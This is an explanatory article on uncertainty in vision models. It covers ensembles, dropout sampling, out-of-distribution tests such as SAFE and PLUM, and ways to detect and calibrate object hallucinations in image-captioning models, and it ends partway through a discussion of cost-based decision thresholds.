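A pedestrian in thick fog may appear in an image as a grey smear that could just as easily be a post. This kind of uncertainty, which comes from the image itself, is called aleatoric. A better camera or a closer view might settle whether the smear is a person, but more training photographs would not.

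Suppose a detector trained on European streets is shown a kangaroo standing upright beside the road in bright daylight. The picture is clear, but the model has never learned what a kangaroo looks like. This causes epistemic uncertainty, which labelled pictures of kangaroos would reduce but a better camera would not. The two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. If the training photographs contained no fog, for example, the foggy pedestrian also causes epistemic uncertainty.

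A single confidence score cannot distinguish a blurred person from an animal that the model has no basis for judging, because either could score 0.5. One way to tell them apart is to train several detectors, called an ensemble, on the same photographs from different random starting values and compare their answers. The detectors should agree where the training data determine the answer, but elsewhere their answers depend partly on the starting values and can differ.

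Entropy measures how undecided a score is. For a score p that a box contains a person, it is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of the average score measures the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average of the five separate entropies leaves the part that is due to disagreement:

disagreement = H(average score) − average of H(score)

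Here are three invented boxes, each scored for "person" by five detectors:

| Box | Five scores | Average score | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in fog | 0.50, 0.55, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Kangaroo | 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Another kangaroo | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

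The five detectors' average score is 0.5 for both the pedestrian in the fog and the first kangaroo. Each detector scores the pedestrian near 0.5. For the kangaroo, four of the five give extreme scores, some close to 0 and others close to 1, so half of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement between detectors.

All five detectors mistake the second kangaroo for a person, and neither measure flags the error. This can easily happen because the detectors learned from the same photographs. If every upright shape of a certain height in those photographs was a person, all five can learn that rule, whatever random weights they started from. Detectors that have only seen complete bicycles could likewise all report a wheel that isn't there. So although disagreement among detectors is good evidence that something is wrong, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

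### Repeated runs with dropout

Training five detectors takes about five times as much computing as training one. A method that needs less computing uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step. Normally the software turns dropout off after training. If it stays on, each run on the same image uses a slightly different network, and the runs can serve as a rough substitute for an ensemble.

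*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to apply this to object detection. They ran the detector SSD up to 42 times on each image. In one example, a single run produced 9 boxes and 42 runs produced 393. They grouped boxes with an IoU of at least 0.95, averaged the scores for each label within a group, and rejected the group if the entropy of the averages was above a limit. This entropy is the total uncertainty from the table above, so the method doesn't distinguish between a pedestrian who is hard to see in fog and a kangaroo that the runs label differently.

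They tested it on computer-generated pictures of rooms containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of which the detector did not know. For each method, they used the settings that gave the best F1:

| Method | Known labels on unknown objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, one run | 18,331 | 16.5% | 32.8% |
| SSD, one run, with a limit on entropy | 12,638 | 16.0% | 39.2% |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 20,991 | 21.4% | 36.4% |
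| Dropout, 42 runs | 32,034 | 27.8% | 34.7% |

Miller and colleagues emphasise that dropout gave 12.3% more recall than the ordinary detector at the same precision, or 15.1% more precision at the same recall. But at the settings in the table, it also gave more unknown objects the labels of known classes. With 42 runs, recall was 68% higher than with ordinary SSD, and there were 75% more of these errors. Some of the increase may come from counting the same object more than once, because the strict IoU limit often leaves several groups of boxes on one object. Applying the entropy limit to a single run cut the errors by 31% with almost no loss of recall and almost no extra computation.

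Repeated runs also take time. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, five take 100 milliseconds and 42 take 840, unless they run in parallel on additional hardware. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 11.7 metres in 840. Dropout can take less time if it affects only the later layers, because the software can then compute the earlier layers once and reuse the result.

### Looking at the features inside the network

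Before a detector scores a box, it converts that part of the image into a list of numbers, called features. Boxes on similar objects usually have similar features, so the features for each known kind of object tend to form a cluster. A box whose features are far from every cluster probably shows something unfamiliar, even if its score is high. Measuring this distance takes only one run of the detector.

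*SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) is an influential method of this type. It takes the features of each box from four layers whose outputs tend to become abnormally large on unfamiliar input. A small additional network then classifies these features as normal or abnormal. Wilson and colleagues trained this network without pictures of unknown objects. They shifted every pixel value in the ordinary training pictures slightly in the direction that most increased the detector's error, and taught the small network to distinguish the features of the altered pictures from those of the originals.

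The most recent method is PLUM, which Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, describe as a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that the box covers an object of a known class. The test measures how far the box's features z are from the nearest class:

distance = minimum over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c in the training images, and Σ describes how much features vary within a class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to a deviation in a direction in which known objects rarely differ. The test then compares the result with the distances of n reference boxes from the training images:

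u = (1 + number of reference boxes at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 reference boxes are at least as far away, u is 10 / 1,000 = 0.01. The test flags a box as unknown when u is below a chosen level, such as 0.05. In one example, Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe as a horse with a score of 0.96. The giraffe had a u of 0.002, while a real horse had a u of 0.92.

The choice of reference boxes is new. Small boxes, and boxes cut off by the edge of the picture, have unusual features even when they show ordinary objects. In a made-up example from Lee and colleagues, the average distance is 10 for small known objects and 12 for small unknown ones, but 0 for large known objects and 2 for large unknown ones. A single limit that keeps 95% of the known objects is about 11.3, and almost no large unknown object reaches it. PLUM therefore sorts boxes into eight groups, by four sizes and by whether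 they touch the edge, and compares each box only with its own group. It also corrects for differences in size within a group.

In real driving scenes from the BDD100K collection, comparing every box with all the reference boxes at a level of 5% wrongly flagged between 0% and 37% of known objects, depending on the group. With PLUM, the range was 2.6% to 5.8%. On Pascal VOC, PLUM raised the AUROC for separating known and unknown objects from 0.74 to 0.93.

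The choice of layer matters as well. PLUM uses the last layer before the ones that only locate and classify known objects. When Lee and colleagues applied the same test to the two layers just before the final scores, the AUROC on Pascal VOC was only 0.60 and 0.65. They explain that a network trained to tell cows from horses doesn't need to keep the information that would distinguish either from an elephant. This loss of information would also help explain why the final scores can be so confident.

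### Error rates on the standard test

The standard test uses a detector trained on Pascal VOC or BDD100K. Boxes on pictures from the same collection count as known, and boxes on selected pictures from COCO or OpenImages, which should contain none of the known objects, count as unknown. Researchers set each method's limit so that 95% of the known boxes pass, and then measure what share of the unknown boxes also pass. This share is called FPR95. Lee and colleagues report these figures for Faster R-CNN:

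| Method | Pascal VOC, unknown from COCO | Pascal VOC, unknown from OpenImages | BDD100K, unknown from COCO | BDD100K, unknown from OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own highest score | 72% | 75% | 81% | 79% |
| SAFE | 51% | 24% | 24% | 14% |
| PLUM | 44% | 29% | 24% | 14% |

Both methods are far better than the detector's own score, but they still miss between one in seven and one in two of the unknown objects. They also reject 5% of the known ones, so false warnings can outnumber correct ones when unknown objects are rare. The BDD100K test with COCO pictures had 206,339 known boxes and 2,382 unknown ones. PLUM would catch about 1,800 of the unknown boxes and wrongly flag about 10,300 known ones, so only 15% of its warnings would be correct.

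SAFE's scores also overstate how well it detects unknown objects. Because the known and unknown boxes come from different collections, a method can do well by recognising the style of the photographs. Lee and colleagues checked this by placing boxes on empty background. SAFE still separated the two collections, in one case with an AUROC more than 43 points away from chance (50 on a scale of 0 to 100). When they took both the known and unknown objects from COCO, SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points. It had been 78.6 on the standard test, so this drop would leave it barely above chance. PLUM's AUROC changed by only 0.6 points. However, on Pascal VOC with OpenImages, PLUM also separated empty background boxes, with an AUROC of 73.5, so part of its success there comes from something other than the objects.

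The labels in the standard test contain errors too. Wu and colleagues ran a detector that recognises over 500 kinds of object on the 1,852 OpenImages pictures and found known objects, such as cars, in 104 of them. These objects made up 12.8% of detections from the model trained on Pascal VOC and 13.8% from the one trained on BDD100K. The test counts each correctly detected car in these pictures as an error. Removing the pictures lowered FPR95 by 9.9 percentage points for Pascal VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K. Lee and colleagues use the same benchmark, so their error rates for OpenImages are probably somewhat too high.

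Conversely, about 9% of the Pascal VOC pictures and 17% of the BDD100K pictures contain objects from outside the known classes, including penguins and camels. If a detector labels a camel as a horse and the filter rejects the box, the test counts this as wrongly rejecting a known object. Keeping 95% of the supposedly known boxes then requires a more lenient limit, which lets more unknown objects through. All of these counts are estimates because they rely on another detector to find the mislabelled objects.

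### Training with near misses

A filter acts only after the detector has reported something. Wu and colleagues, who had first worked on YOLO detectors, also tried to prevent the false reports by training. A language model suggested kinds of object that resemble the known ones without belonging to them, and the researchers collected about 2,000 pictures of these. They then trained the detector for another 20 passes through its original data and the new pictures together, treating everything in the new pictures as background:

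L = L(original data) + λ × L(near misses),

where λ sets the weight of the near misses. This teaches the detector that looking roughly like a known object is not enough.

The tests used two new sets of 1,000 pictures each. Pictures that contained known objects were removed automatically. One set shows objects similar to the known classes, and the other shows very different objects or none at all. Any box the detector reports on these pictures with a score of at least 0.25 counts as false. The table gives the totals for both sets with YOLOv10. The filter, called KNN, compares a box's features with the most similar ones from known objects.

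| Version of YOLOv10 | False detections, trained on BDD100K | False detections, trained on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,367 | 1,386 |
| Original with filter | 734 | 617 |
| Trained with near misses | 218 | 457 |
| Trained with near misses, with filter | 127 | 194 |

Near-miss training alone removed 84% of the false detections for the BDD100K detector and 67% for the Pascal VOC one. Adding the filter raised these figures to 91% and 86%. The training lowered average precision by about one point and adds no computing time in use, while the filter takes 0.3 milliseconds. The filter presumably also discards about 5% of the detections of known objects, since such filters are usually set that way. The counts of false detections do not show this loss. With Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, a more recent type of detector, the training and filter together removed 72% to 91% of the false detections.

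The method can also repair a specific error after someone has noticed it. The BDD100K detector detected more than 1,000 pedestrians in pictures of horses. After training with 100 of the horse pictures, it detected about 300 in the remaining ones. That is a large improvement for so little data, but it depends on knowing that horses are the problem. Using the method more generally means guessing which near misses will matter, and the results depend on the guess. Training with near misses closest in meaning to the known classes removed more false detections than training with distant ones, but it also lowered average precision more.

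### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

All of these methods test for differences from the training data, so they may miss objects that a detector hallucinates because the scene is familiar. For example, the fork and frame of a bicycle with no front wheel may produce wheel-like features, causing the detector to report a wheel. Those features may lie well inside the cluster for wheels, in which case a distance-based test would not flag the box.

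None of these studies measured how often this happens, and the standard test could not detect it. Lee and colleagues count every box in an image from the known dataset as known, so a good method is supposed to accept even a car reported on an empty stretch of road in BDD100K. Their hypotheses also omit this case, since they cover only boxes that contain an object, whether of a known class or another class.

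A detector can label an object correctly even when the object looks unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues found that filters often rated birds with rare shapes or colours in Pascal VOC as more foreign than objects that really were unknown. Leaving out such unusual examples of all the known classes lowered the KNN filter's FPR95 from 54% to 45%. In use, however, a filter that rejects an unusual bird removes a correct detection. A filter can also accept a wrong label when an unknown object resembles a known one. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a zebra looked so much like a horse that PLUM accepted the label "horse".

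Near-miss training may reduce some errors caused by the scene. Wu and colleagues found that the parts of a picture that contributed most to false reports of birds were often green vegetation rather than any object. After near-miss training, the detector relied more on the object and less on the background. This evidence comes from a few example pictures, and the tests used pictures without any known objects, so it is unclear whether the effect extends to missing parts of familiar things. Researchers could test this directly by training a detector on photographs of incomplete bicycles, treating the place of each missing part as background, and then counting how many missing wheels it still reports.

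## Confidence in models that describe images in words

Captions come without the confidence scores that an object detector attaches to every box. A score for how far to trust a word such as "fork" can be derived from four common sources: the probability the model gave the word, the agreement among repeated answers, signals inside the network, and a number the model states when asked.

Suppose a photograph shows a plate of pasta, a glass of water and a folded napkin on a table, but no cutlery. A model writes, "A plate of pasta and a glass of water stand on a table. A fork lies beside the plate." The fork is hallucinated. A confidence score can help by ranking "fork" below "plate" and "glass". It can also be calibrated, so that about 70% of the objects with a confidence of 0.7 are really there. Most studies measure only ranking, which they report as AUROC, usually on a scale where 50 is chance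 and 100 is perfect.

### The probability of the word

After writing "A" at the start of the second sentence, the model computes a probability for every possible next word. Say it gives 0.7 to "fork" and 0.1 each to "napkin", "knife" and "spoon". One measure of uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the chosen word's probability, which for "fork" is −log₂ 0.7 = 0.51. Another is the entropy of all four probabilities, which is 1.36. Higher values of either measure suggest a hallucination.

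Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested both measures on captions that six open models wrote for 5,000 COCO photographs. They used CHAIR to decide which objects were hallucinated and scored only the first mention of each object. The average AUROC was 70.3 for the negative logarithm and 71.9 for entropy.

The 0.7 for "fork" is the probability that the next word is "fork", not the probability that there is a fork in the picture. If the photograph had shown both a fork and a knife, the model could have mentioned either one first, so each word might have received 0.5 even though both objects were present. After "a knife and", "fork" might receive 0.95 whatever the photograph shows.

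Recalibration can correct this on average. Someone could collect many mentions with a probability near 0.5, find that 85% of the objects are real, and report 0.85 instead. But this group would still include both objects about which the model was uncertain and objects that merely competed with others for the same place in the sentence, so recalibration would not rank the mentions any better.

### Agreement among repeated answers

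Because the software picks words partly at random, it can produce several answers to the same question. Suppose someone asks what lies beside the plate, and ten runs give "a fork" four times, "there is a fork" three times, "a knife" twice and "a napkin" once. If we treat these as four different answers, their entropy is 1.85 bits. Semantic entropy, a measure first developed for text-only models, groups answers with the same meaning before counting. The groups then contain seven, two and one answers, and the entropy falls to 1.16 bits. Unlike word probabilities, semantic entropy leaves out uncertainty that is only about wording.

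Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, compared semantic entropy with other scores on four models and four sets of questions about images. GPT-5 judged which answers were correct. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 63.5 to 86.4 for the two versions of LLaVA-1.5, 64.2 to 73.7 for InternVL3.5-8B, and only 50.9 to 60.1 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Perplexity, which summarises the probabilities of all the words in a single answer, ranked the Qwen model's answers better than semantic entropy did on every set. Semantic entropy also took 7.1 seconds per question on the smaller LLaVA model, compared with less than one second for methods that need only one answer.

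Repeated answers can agree and still be wrong, as can an ensemble of detectors that all mistake a kangaroo for a person. If the model strongly associates forks with plates, it may report a fork in all ten runs even when the image contains none. The share of runs that mention a fork measures how consistently the model gives that answer, not the probability that a fork is present.

### Does the answer depend on the image?

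Park and colleagues designed VAUQ to catch answers that the model gives with confidence but without much help from the image. It first measures the average entropy of the model's word probabilities over the answer, H. Then it hides the most relevant parts of the image and measures the entropy again for the same answer. The difference is the image information:

image information = H(key parts hidden) − H(full image)

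uncertainty score = H(full image) − α × image information

Here α sets how much the image information counts. Suppose the answers "pasta" and "fork" both have an entropy of 0.5 with the full image. When the software hides the key parts, the entropy rises to 2.0 for "pasta" but only to 0.6 for "fork". With α = 1, the scores are 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 for "pasta" and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for "fork". "Fork" is more suspect because hiding the evidence barely raised the model's uncertainty.

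VAUQ finds the key parts of the image by adding up the attention from the answer's words to each patch in the network's middle layers. It then hides the patches with the highest totals. On a set of questions where people had marked the relevant region, hiding these patches gave an AUROC of 77.8 with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 78.6 for hiding the marked region and 75.2 for hiding the whole image.

The clearest evidence for the method comes from ViLP, a test that pairs each question with two kinds of picture. In one the answer agrees with common knowledge, and in the other it does not. These are the AUROC values:

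| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, expected answer | LLaVA-1.5-7B, unexpected answer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, expected answer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unexpected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy alone | 83.2 | 48.4 | 68.4 | 44.5 |
| Image information alone | 60.9 | 75.2 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| VAUQ (both) | 83.6 | 70.4 | 68.1 | 60.1 |

Entropy works well when the usual answer is right. On unexpected pictures its score falls below 50, which means the models were slightly more certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Semantic entropy and stated confidence also became much worse on these pictures. Image information works better on unexpected pictures than on those where the usual answer is right, so combining it with entropy is a reasonable compromise when the kind of picture isn't known in advance.

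VAUQ ranked answers best in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, though some of the margins are tiny. Its scores also depend on how its settings are tuned. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on CVBench, one of the four question sets, it reached an AUROC of 73.2 with settings tuned on CVBench itself. With settings tuned on another set, it reached 72.3, still ahead of the best competing method's 71.1.

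An answer can depend on the image and still be wrong. If the model mistook the folded napkin for a fork, hiding the napkin could raise the entropy a lot, and VAUQ would score "fork" as well supported. The score is also not a probability, since it can be negative or greater than 1. Converting it to one would require fitting a mapping on labelled answers, as with Platt scaling for detectors.

### Unstable patches of the image

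The methods so far use the model's output probabilities or its answers, though VAUQ also uses attention to decide what to hide. Researchers with access to the network can also examine how it processes the image. *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations* (Seo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the vision encoder, which divides the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a visual token.

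Their method changes the image very slightly, in a way chosen to disturb the encoder, and measures how far each visual token moves in the encoder's early layers. They argue from theory and experiments that tokens that move a lot have high epistemic uncertainty, and they found that such tokens correlate positively with hallucinations. In the example, the representation of the patches that show the folded napkin might stay stable or shift a lot under such a change.

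Seo and colleagues use the uncertainty of image patches to prevent hallucinations rather than to flag them. Their method stops other patches from drawing on the uncertain ones through attention in the middle layers of the vision encoder, so the uncertain patches have less influence on the final representation of the image. They report that this significantly reduces hallucinated objects, although it changes only the vision encoder, and that it can be combined with other remedies.

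This is good evidence that some hallucinations begin before the language half of the model generates any text. But instability is a property of an image patch, so turning it into a confidence score for the word "fork" would take a further step. It would also be a poor guide if the encoder represented the napkin correctly and the language half added the fork because it had just written "beside the plate".

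### Correcting for where a word appears

Models usually mention a hallucinated object only once, and late in the caption. A program trained to find hallucinations can therefore do fairly well by learning these two patterns, without using the image. *HaloProbe* uses two networks to separate such patterns from the evidence inside the model.

The first network estimates f, the probability that an object is real, from 4,102 numbers for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Nearly all of these describe attention to the image in each part of the model, both when it writes the word and at the next step. The others include the word's probability, its position and how many times the object has been mentioned. During training, the researchers balance the data so that real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position and number of mentions. Position and repetition alone then don't predict whether an object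 is real, so the network has to learn from the internal signals.

The second network estimates g, the probability that an object is real given only its position and number of mentions, from data with the natural proportions. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(real) = f × g / (f × g + (1 − f) × (1 − g))

Suppose f is 0.2 for the fork, so the internal signals are four times as likely for a hallucinated object as for a real one. If 70% of objects first mentioned at that point in a caption are real, P(real) is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) = 0.37. At the start of a caption, where perhaps 95% of objects are real, the same signals would give 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) = 0.83.

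On captions of COCO photographs, HaloProbe had an AUROC of 93.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 91.8 for Shikra and 93.6 for MiniGPT-4. The best earlier method had reported 90.2 for LLaVA-1.5, but on a different random sample of COCO photographs. Accuracy is less informative here. HaloProbe was right about 90.0% of LLaVA's objects, but a program that called every object real would have been right about 84.6%. To see which inputs mattered, the researchers replaced some of them with random noise:

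| Inputs that remain | AUROC for LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|
| All | 93.5 |
| All except word probabilities | 92.9 |
| Attention and word probabilities only | 92.1 |
| All except attention | 82.8 |
| Position and repetition only | 81.7 |

The detailed pattern of attention to the image is useful, but the total amount is not. Word probabilities add little once the program has the other information.

In another test, the researchers used data in which position gave no hint. The first network's AUROC was 87.7 after balanced training and 87.6 after ordinary training, so the ranking of its scores barely changed. Its accuracy was higher after balanced training, at 77.6% compared with 72.5%, because more of the scores fell on the right side of the cut-off.

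The hardest test used hallucinated objects from early in captions and real ones from late, the reverse of the usual pattern. HaloProbe was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a program trained in the ordinary way and 50% for guessing. HaloProbe's correction for position helps, but position still causes errors in these cases.

HaloProbe's output is a true probability only if f and g are both calibrated, and neither AUROC nor accuracy measures calibration. The estimate of g is also specific to a particular model and prompt, so anyone who changes either would need new labelled captions.

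A ranking and a cut-off are enough to remove many hallucinated objects from captions. When GPT-5 edited captions to remove the objects that HaloProbe had classed as hallucinated, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with a hallucinated object fell from 51.6% to 17.6%. The share fell from 24.8% to 12.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL and from 31.6% to 16.6% for InternVL3.5. A combined measure of precision and recall for the objects mentioned stayed about the same or improved slightly, so the editing did not simply strip real objects from the captions.

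### How internal signals hold up

Chen and colleagues ran the most demanding test of internal signals. They examined the two measures based on word probabilities and five methods that use the model's internal computations and need no training. They compared all seven with a rule that ignores the image and the caption's meaning, and assumes that the later an object appears in the caption, the more likely it is to be hallucinated.

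| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC over six models | Share of the score's change due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence | how well the image patches alone predict the word | 76.2 | none |
| Contextual Lens | similarity between the word and the image patches inside the network | 73.2 | 20% |
| GLSim | similarity to image patches and to the end of the prompt | 79.5 | 67% |
| SVAR | attention to the image | 81.3 | 93% |
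| PAS | attention to earlier words in the caption | 81.2 | 98% |
| Position | number of the word in the caption | 79.7 | |
| Relative position | position divided by the caption's length | 80.5 | |

The simple rule is nearly as good as the best methods. The last column, for LLaVA-1.5-13B, suggests why. The researchers took objects from the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted all the earlier sentences. For example, deleting the sentence about the pasta would make the caption begin with "A fork lies beside the plate." The photograph and the claim about the fork would not change, but most of the methods would now rate the fork as less likely to be hallucinated.

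Deleting sentences also removes information, so in a second version the researchers replaced them with text unrelated to the image, which kept the object's position about the same. By comparing the two versions, they estimated that position alone accounted for nearly all of the change in SVAR and PAS.

In a further test, LLaVA-1.5-13B received its original captions with a blank grey image in place of the photograph. A method that relies on the image should then be unable to tell which objects had been in the photograph. Word probability, entropy and Internal Confidence did fall to chance or below. SVAR and PAS hardly changed, although SVAR is supposed to measure attention to the image.

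This dependence on position does no visible harm in ordinary captions. Chen and colleagues suggest that models usually begin with large, obvious objects and mention small ones, which they more often get wrong, later. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to start with the "least obvious, smallest, or hardest-to-see elements", it hallucinated earlier in its captions, and the performance of SVAR and PAS fell to nearly chance. The three methods that depend less on attention did better. A blind person who wants to know about small obstacles might, for example, make such a request.

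The results also differ by the source of the hallucination. When the researchers gave the model the blank image, it still predicted some of the hallucinated words, which suggests that these came from language. On these words, all five internal methods did clearly better than word probabilities. On hallucinations that changed with the image, word probabilities did about as well as the best internal method. Methods that read the model's representation of the image can evidently miss a mistake that is already in it.

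Position explains less in newer models. For the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, no method beat relative position by more than half a point of AUROC. The best method beat it by 3.2 points for InternVL2-8B, 5.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.5 for Gemma-4-E4B. But the best method was SVAR for InternVL and Qwen and GLSim for Gemma, while Contextual Lens fell to an AUROC of 53.9 on Gemma. Someone with a new model would therefore need labelled captions to choose a method.

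Combining methods worked better than choosing one. The researchers trained a simple classifier on several scores and measured its average precision at detecting hallucinated objects. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, random warnings would score 0.23. Position alone scored 0.51, and adding SVAR and PAS made little difference. Adding Contextual Lens and GLSim raised the score to 0.61, adding Internal Confidence raised it to 0.66, and adding the two measures of word probability raised it to 0.71. AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89. These are all gains in ranking, and they again require labelled captions for training.

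This comparison did not include HaloProbe. Its higher AUROC is not directly comparable because it learns from labelled captions and also scores repeated mentions of an object, which are more often correct and so probably easier to classify. Its AUROC falls from 93.5 for the whole system to 87.7 for the first network on position-balanced data, which suggests that it depends less on position than SVAR and PAS do.

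### Confidence that the model states

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model, "How certain are you, from 0 to 100, that there is a fork?" The model might answer "95". It writes this number the way it writes any other text, so the number can reflect how people usually answer such questions as well as what the image shows.

In tests by Park and colleagues, stated confidence was a weak basis for ranking. Its AUROC was below 60 in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and never above 71.7. One likely reason is that models state high numbers for almost everything. If a model answers "95" about both the fork and the plate, the score can't rank one above the other, even after recalibration.

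The alternative is to train the model to state better numbers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, do this with pictures in which they have blurred the evidence to a known degree. Other software finds the object that a question is about, such as a steak on a plate, and traces its outline. The method then adds random noise inside the outline in a series of small steps:

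number of steps = maximum × (1 − c / 100)

Here c is the confidence the model should learn to state. If the maximum is 500 steps, the untouched steak gets 100, a steak with 100 steps of noise gets 80, and one with 500 steps gets 0. The model first learns to give these numbers. In a second round of training, it learns to prefer c to 100 − c, for example 80 to 20. The questions are about how certain the model is of "the model's answer", as if someone else had given it, because models gave inflated numbers when asked about their own answers.

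Zhao and colleagues report much better calibration on POPE and AMBER, another test of hallucination, with no loss of accuracy. However, they set the target confidence by the amount of noise added to an object, not by measured accuracy. A steak with half of the maximum noise gets a target of 50%, but a model might still recognise it in 90% of such pictures, or in only 10%. The training therefore teaches the model to be less confident about more obscured objects, but its confidence will match its accuracy only if the noise levels are well chosen. The hallucinated fork also differs from these training examples because nothing obscures the place where it would be. The model has to learn low confidence there by generalising from objects that are hard to see.

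A single confidence number also doesn't show which step went wrong. Suppose someone asks whether the diner has everything needed to eat the pasta, and there is no fork. A model could mistakenly see a fork and reason correctly from that to "yes", or it could correctly see that there is no fork and still answer "yes". *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to state two confidence numbers, one for what they see and one for their reasoning.

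The difficulty is that ordinary training data show whether the final answer is right, but not whether the model saw the image correctly. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate visual certainty from two signals. One is the entropy of the model's word probabilities. The other is how much these probabilities change when the method alters the image, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(word) × log₂(p(word) / q(word))

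Here p and q are the probabilities with the two versions of the image. If the probability of "yes" is 0.9 with the original and 0.5 with the altered image, with "no" making up the rest, the divergence is 0.53. If the probability stays at 0.9, the divergence is 0, which suggests that the answer did not come from the image. VAUQ uses a similar idea, but here the signal guides training.

Xiao and colleagues report better calibration and more accurate visual reasoning across thirteen benchmarks, including some unlike the training data. These results are more relevant to calibration than the AUROC results for the other methods. But their estimate of visual certainty, like VAUQ, can miss confident mistakes. A model that confidently mistakes a napkin for a fork can have low entropy and depend strongly on the image.

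### Unclear images and unclear questions

A user who receives a low confidence score may need to know whether to retake a blurred photograph or reword a vague question. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine such scores respond to these problems. They took 600 examples from VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. A quarter were clear, a quarter had poor images, a quarter had poor questions, and in the last quarter the image and question did not fit together well, for instance because the question could refer to several things.

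The AUROC values in this test show how well a score separates unclear examples from clear ones, which is not the same as separating wrong answers from right ones. The table gives two of the nine scores:

| Model | Answer probability: image | Answer probability: question | Answer probability: both together | Semantic entropy: image | Semantic entropy: question | Semantic entropy: both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
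| Kosmos-2 | 40 | 58 | 74 | 60 | 70 | 77 |
| LLaVA | 51 | 54 | 55 | 63 | 73 | 62 |
| Qwen-VL | 84 | 88 | 83 | 85 | 89 | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70 | 78 | 77 | 56 | 71 | 62 |

In all four models, both scores responded more to poor questions than to poor images. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of score. Semantic entropy worked very well on Qwen-VL in these tests, but Park and colleagues found it close to chance at identifying wrong answers from a related model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A score can evidently detect unclear input without identifying which answers are wrong.

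The results for ambiguous questions also call for caution. On a separate set of 60 ambiguous and 80 unambiguous examples, the best score for detecting ambiguity reached an F1 of 0.69 with Qwen-VL, compared with 0.62 to 0.63 when the researchers asked the model directly whether an example was ambiguous. But flagging every example as ambiguous would already give 0.60, and the 0.69 uses the cut-off that worked best on the same examples.

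Wang and colleagues also degraded clear inputs by blurring computer-generated scenes of simple shapes or changing the questions about them. They then counted the answers that went from right to wrong. On questions about whether an object was present, blur made 26.0% of LLaVA's answers wrong, 50.7% of Qwen-VL's and 34.7% of GPT-4o-mini's. These errors include overlooked objects as well as hallucinated ones.

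A useful uncertainty score should rise most when damage to the image or question causes an error. Wang and colleagues tested this by correlating the rise in uncertainty with whether the answer became wrong. The correlation was weak for most scores and varied between models. It was low for blur in all three models, so a blurred image could lead to a wrong answer without a clear rise in the scores. The correlation was higher for spelling mistakes in the question, which the researchers describe as less harmful. That description fits Qwen-VL and GPT-4o-mini, but spelling mistakes made 37.3% of LLaVA's answers about the presence of objects wrong, more than blur did.

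## Does catching hallucinations require calibrated confidence?

Some of these scores rank outputs well without being probabilities. Whether that is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with the score. The argument for calibration has four premises:

1. Models report some objects that are not in the image.
2. A person or a program has to decide which reports to act on.
3. The right decision depends on how likely the report is to be wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs.
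4. Only a calibrated score gives the chance that the report is wrong.

The conclusion is that catching hallucinated objects requires calibrated scores. Models clearly report absent objects, and every use of a detector involves a decision, even if only where to set the threshold. The claims about costs and calibration need closer examination.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a reported object is really there. Acting on the report has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of acting when nothing is there. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of ignoring a real object. Acting is at least as good when (1 − p) × C_false ≤ p × C_miss, which rearranges to

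p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general version for cases where correct decisions also have costs. C_false is then the extra cost of acting on a detection rather than ignoring it when nothing is there, and C_miss is the extra cost of ignoring a detection rather than acting on it when the object is there.

Suppose a camera on a hilltop is used to detect smoke from forest fires. Sending a crew to a fire that doesn't exist counts as a loss of 1, and overlooking a real fire counts as a loss of 99. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01, so a crew should go out even if the chance of a fire is only 1%. Of 100 such trips, on average 99 will be for nothing, but their total loss is 99, the same as the loss from overlooking the one real fire. A good decision rule can therefore accept many hallucinated objects by design. If the two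 losses were swapped, the threshold would be 0.99.

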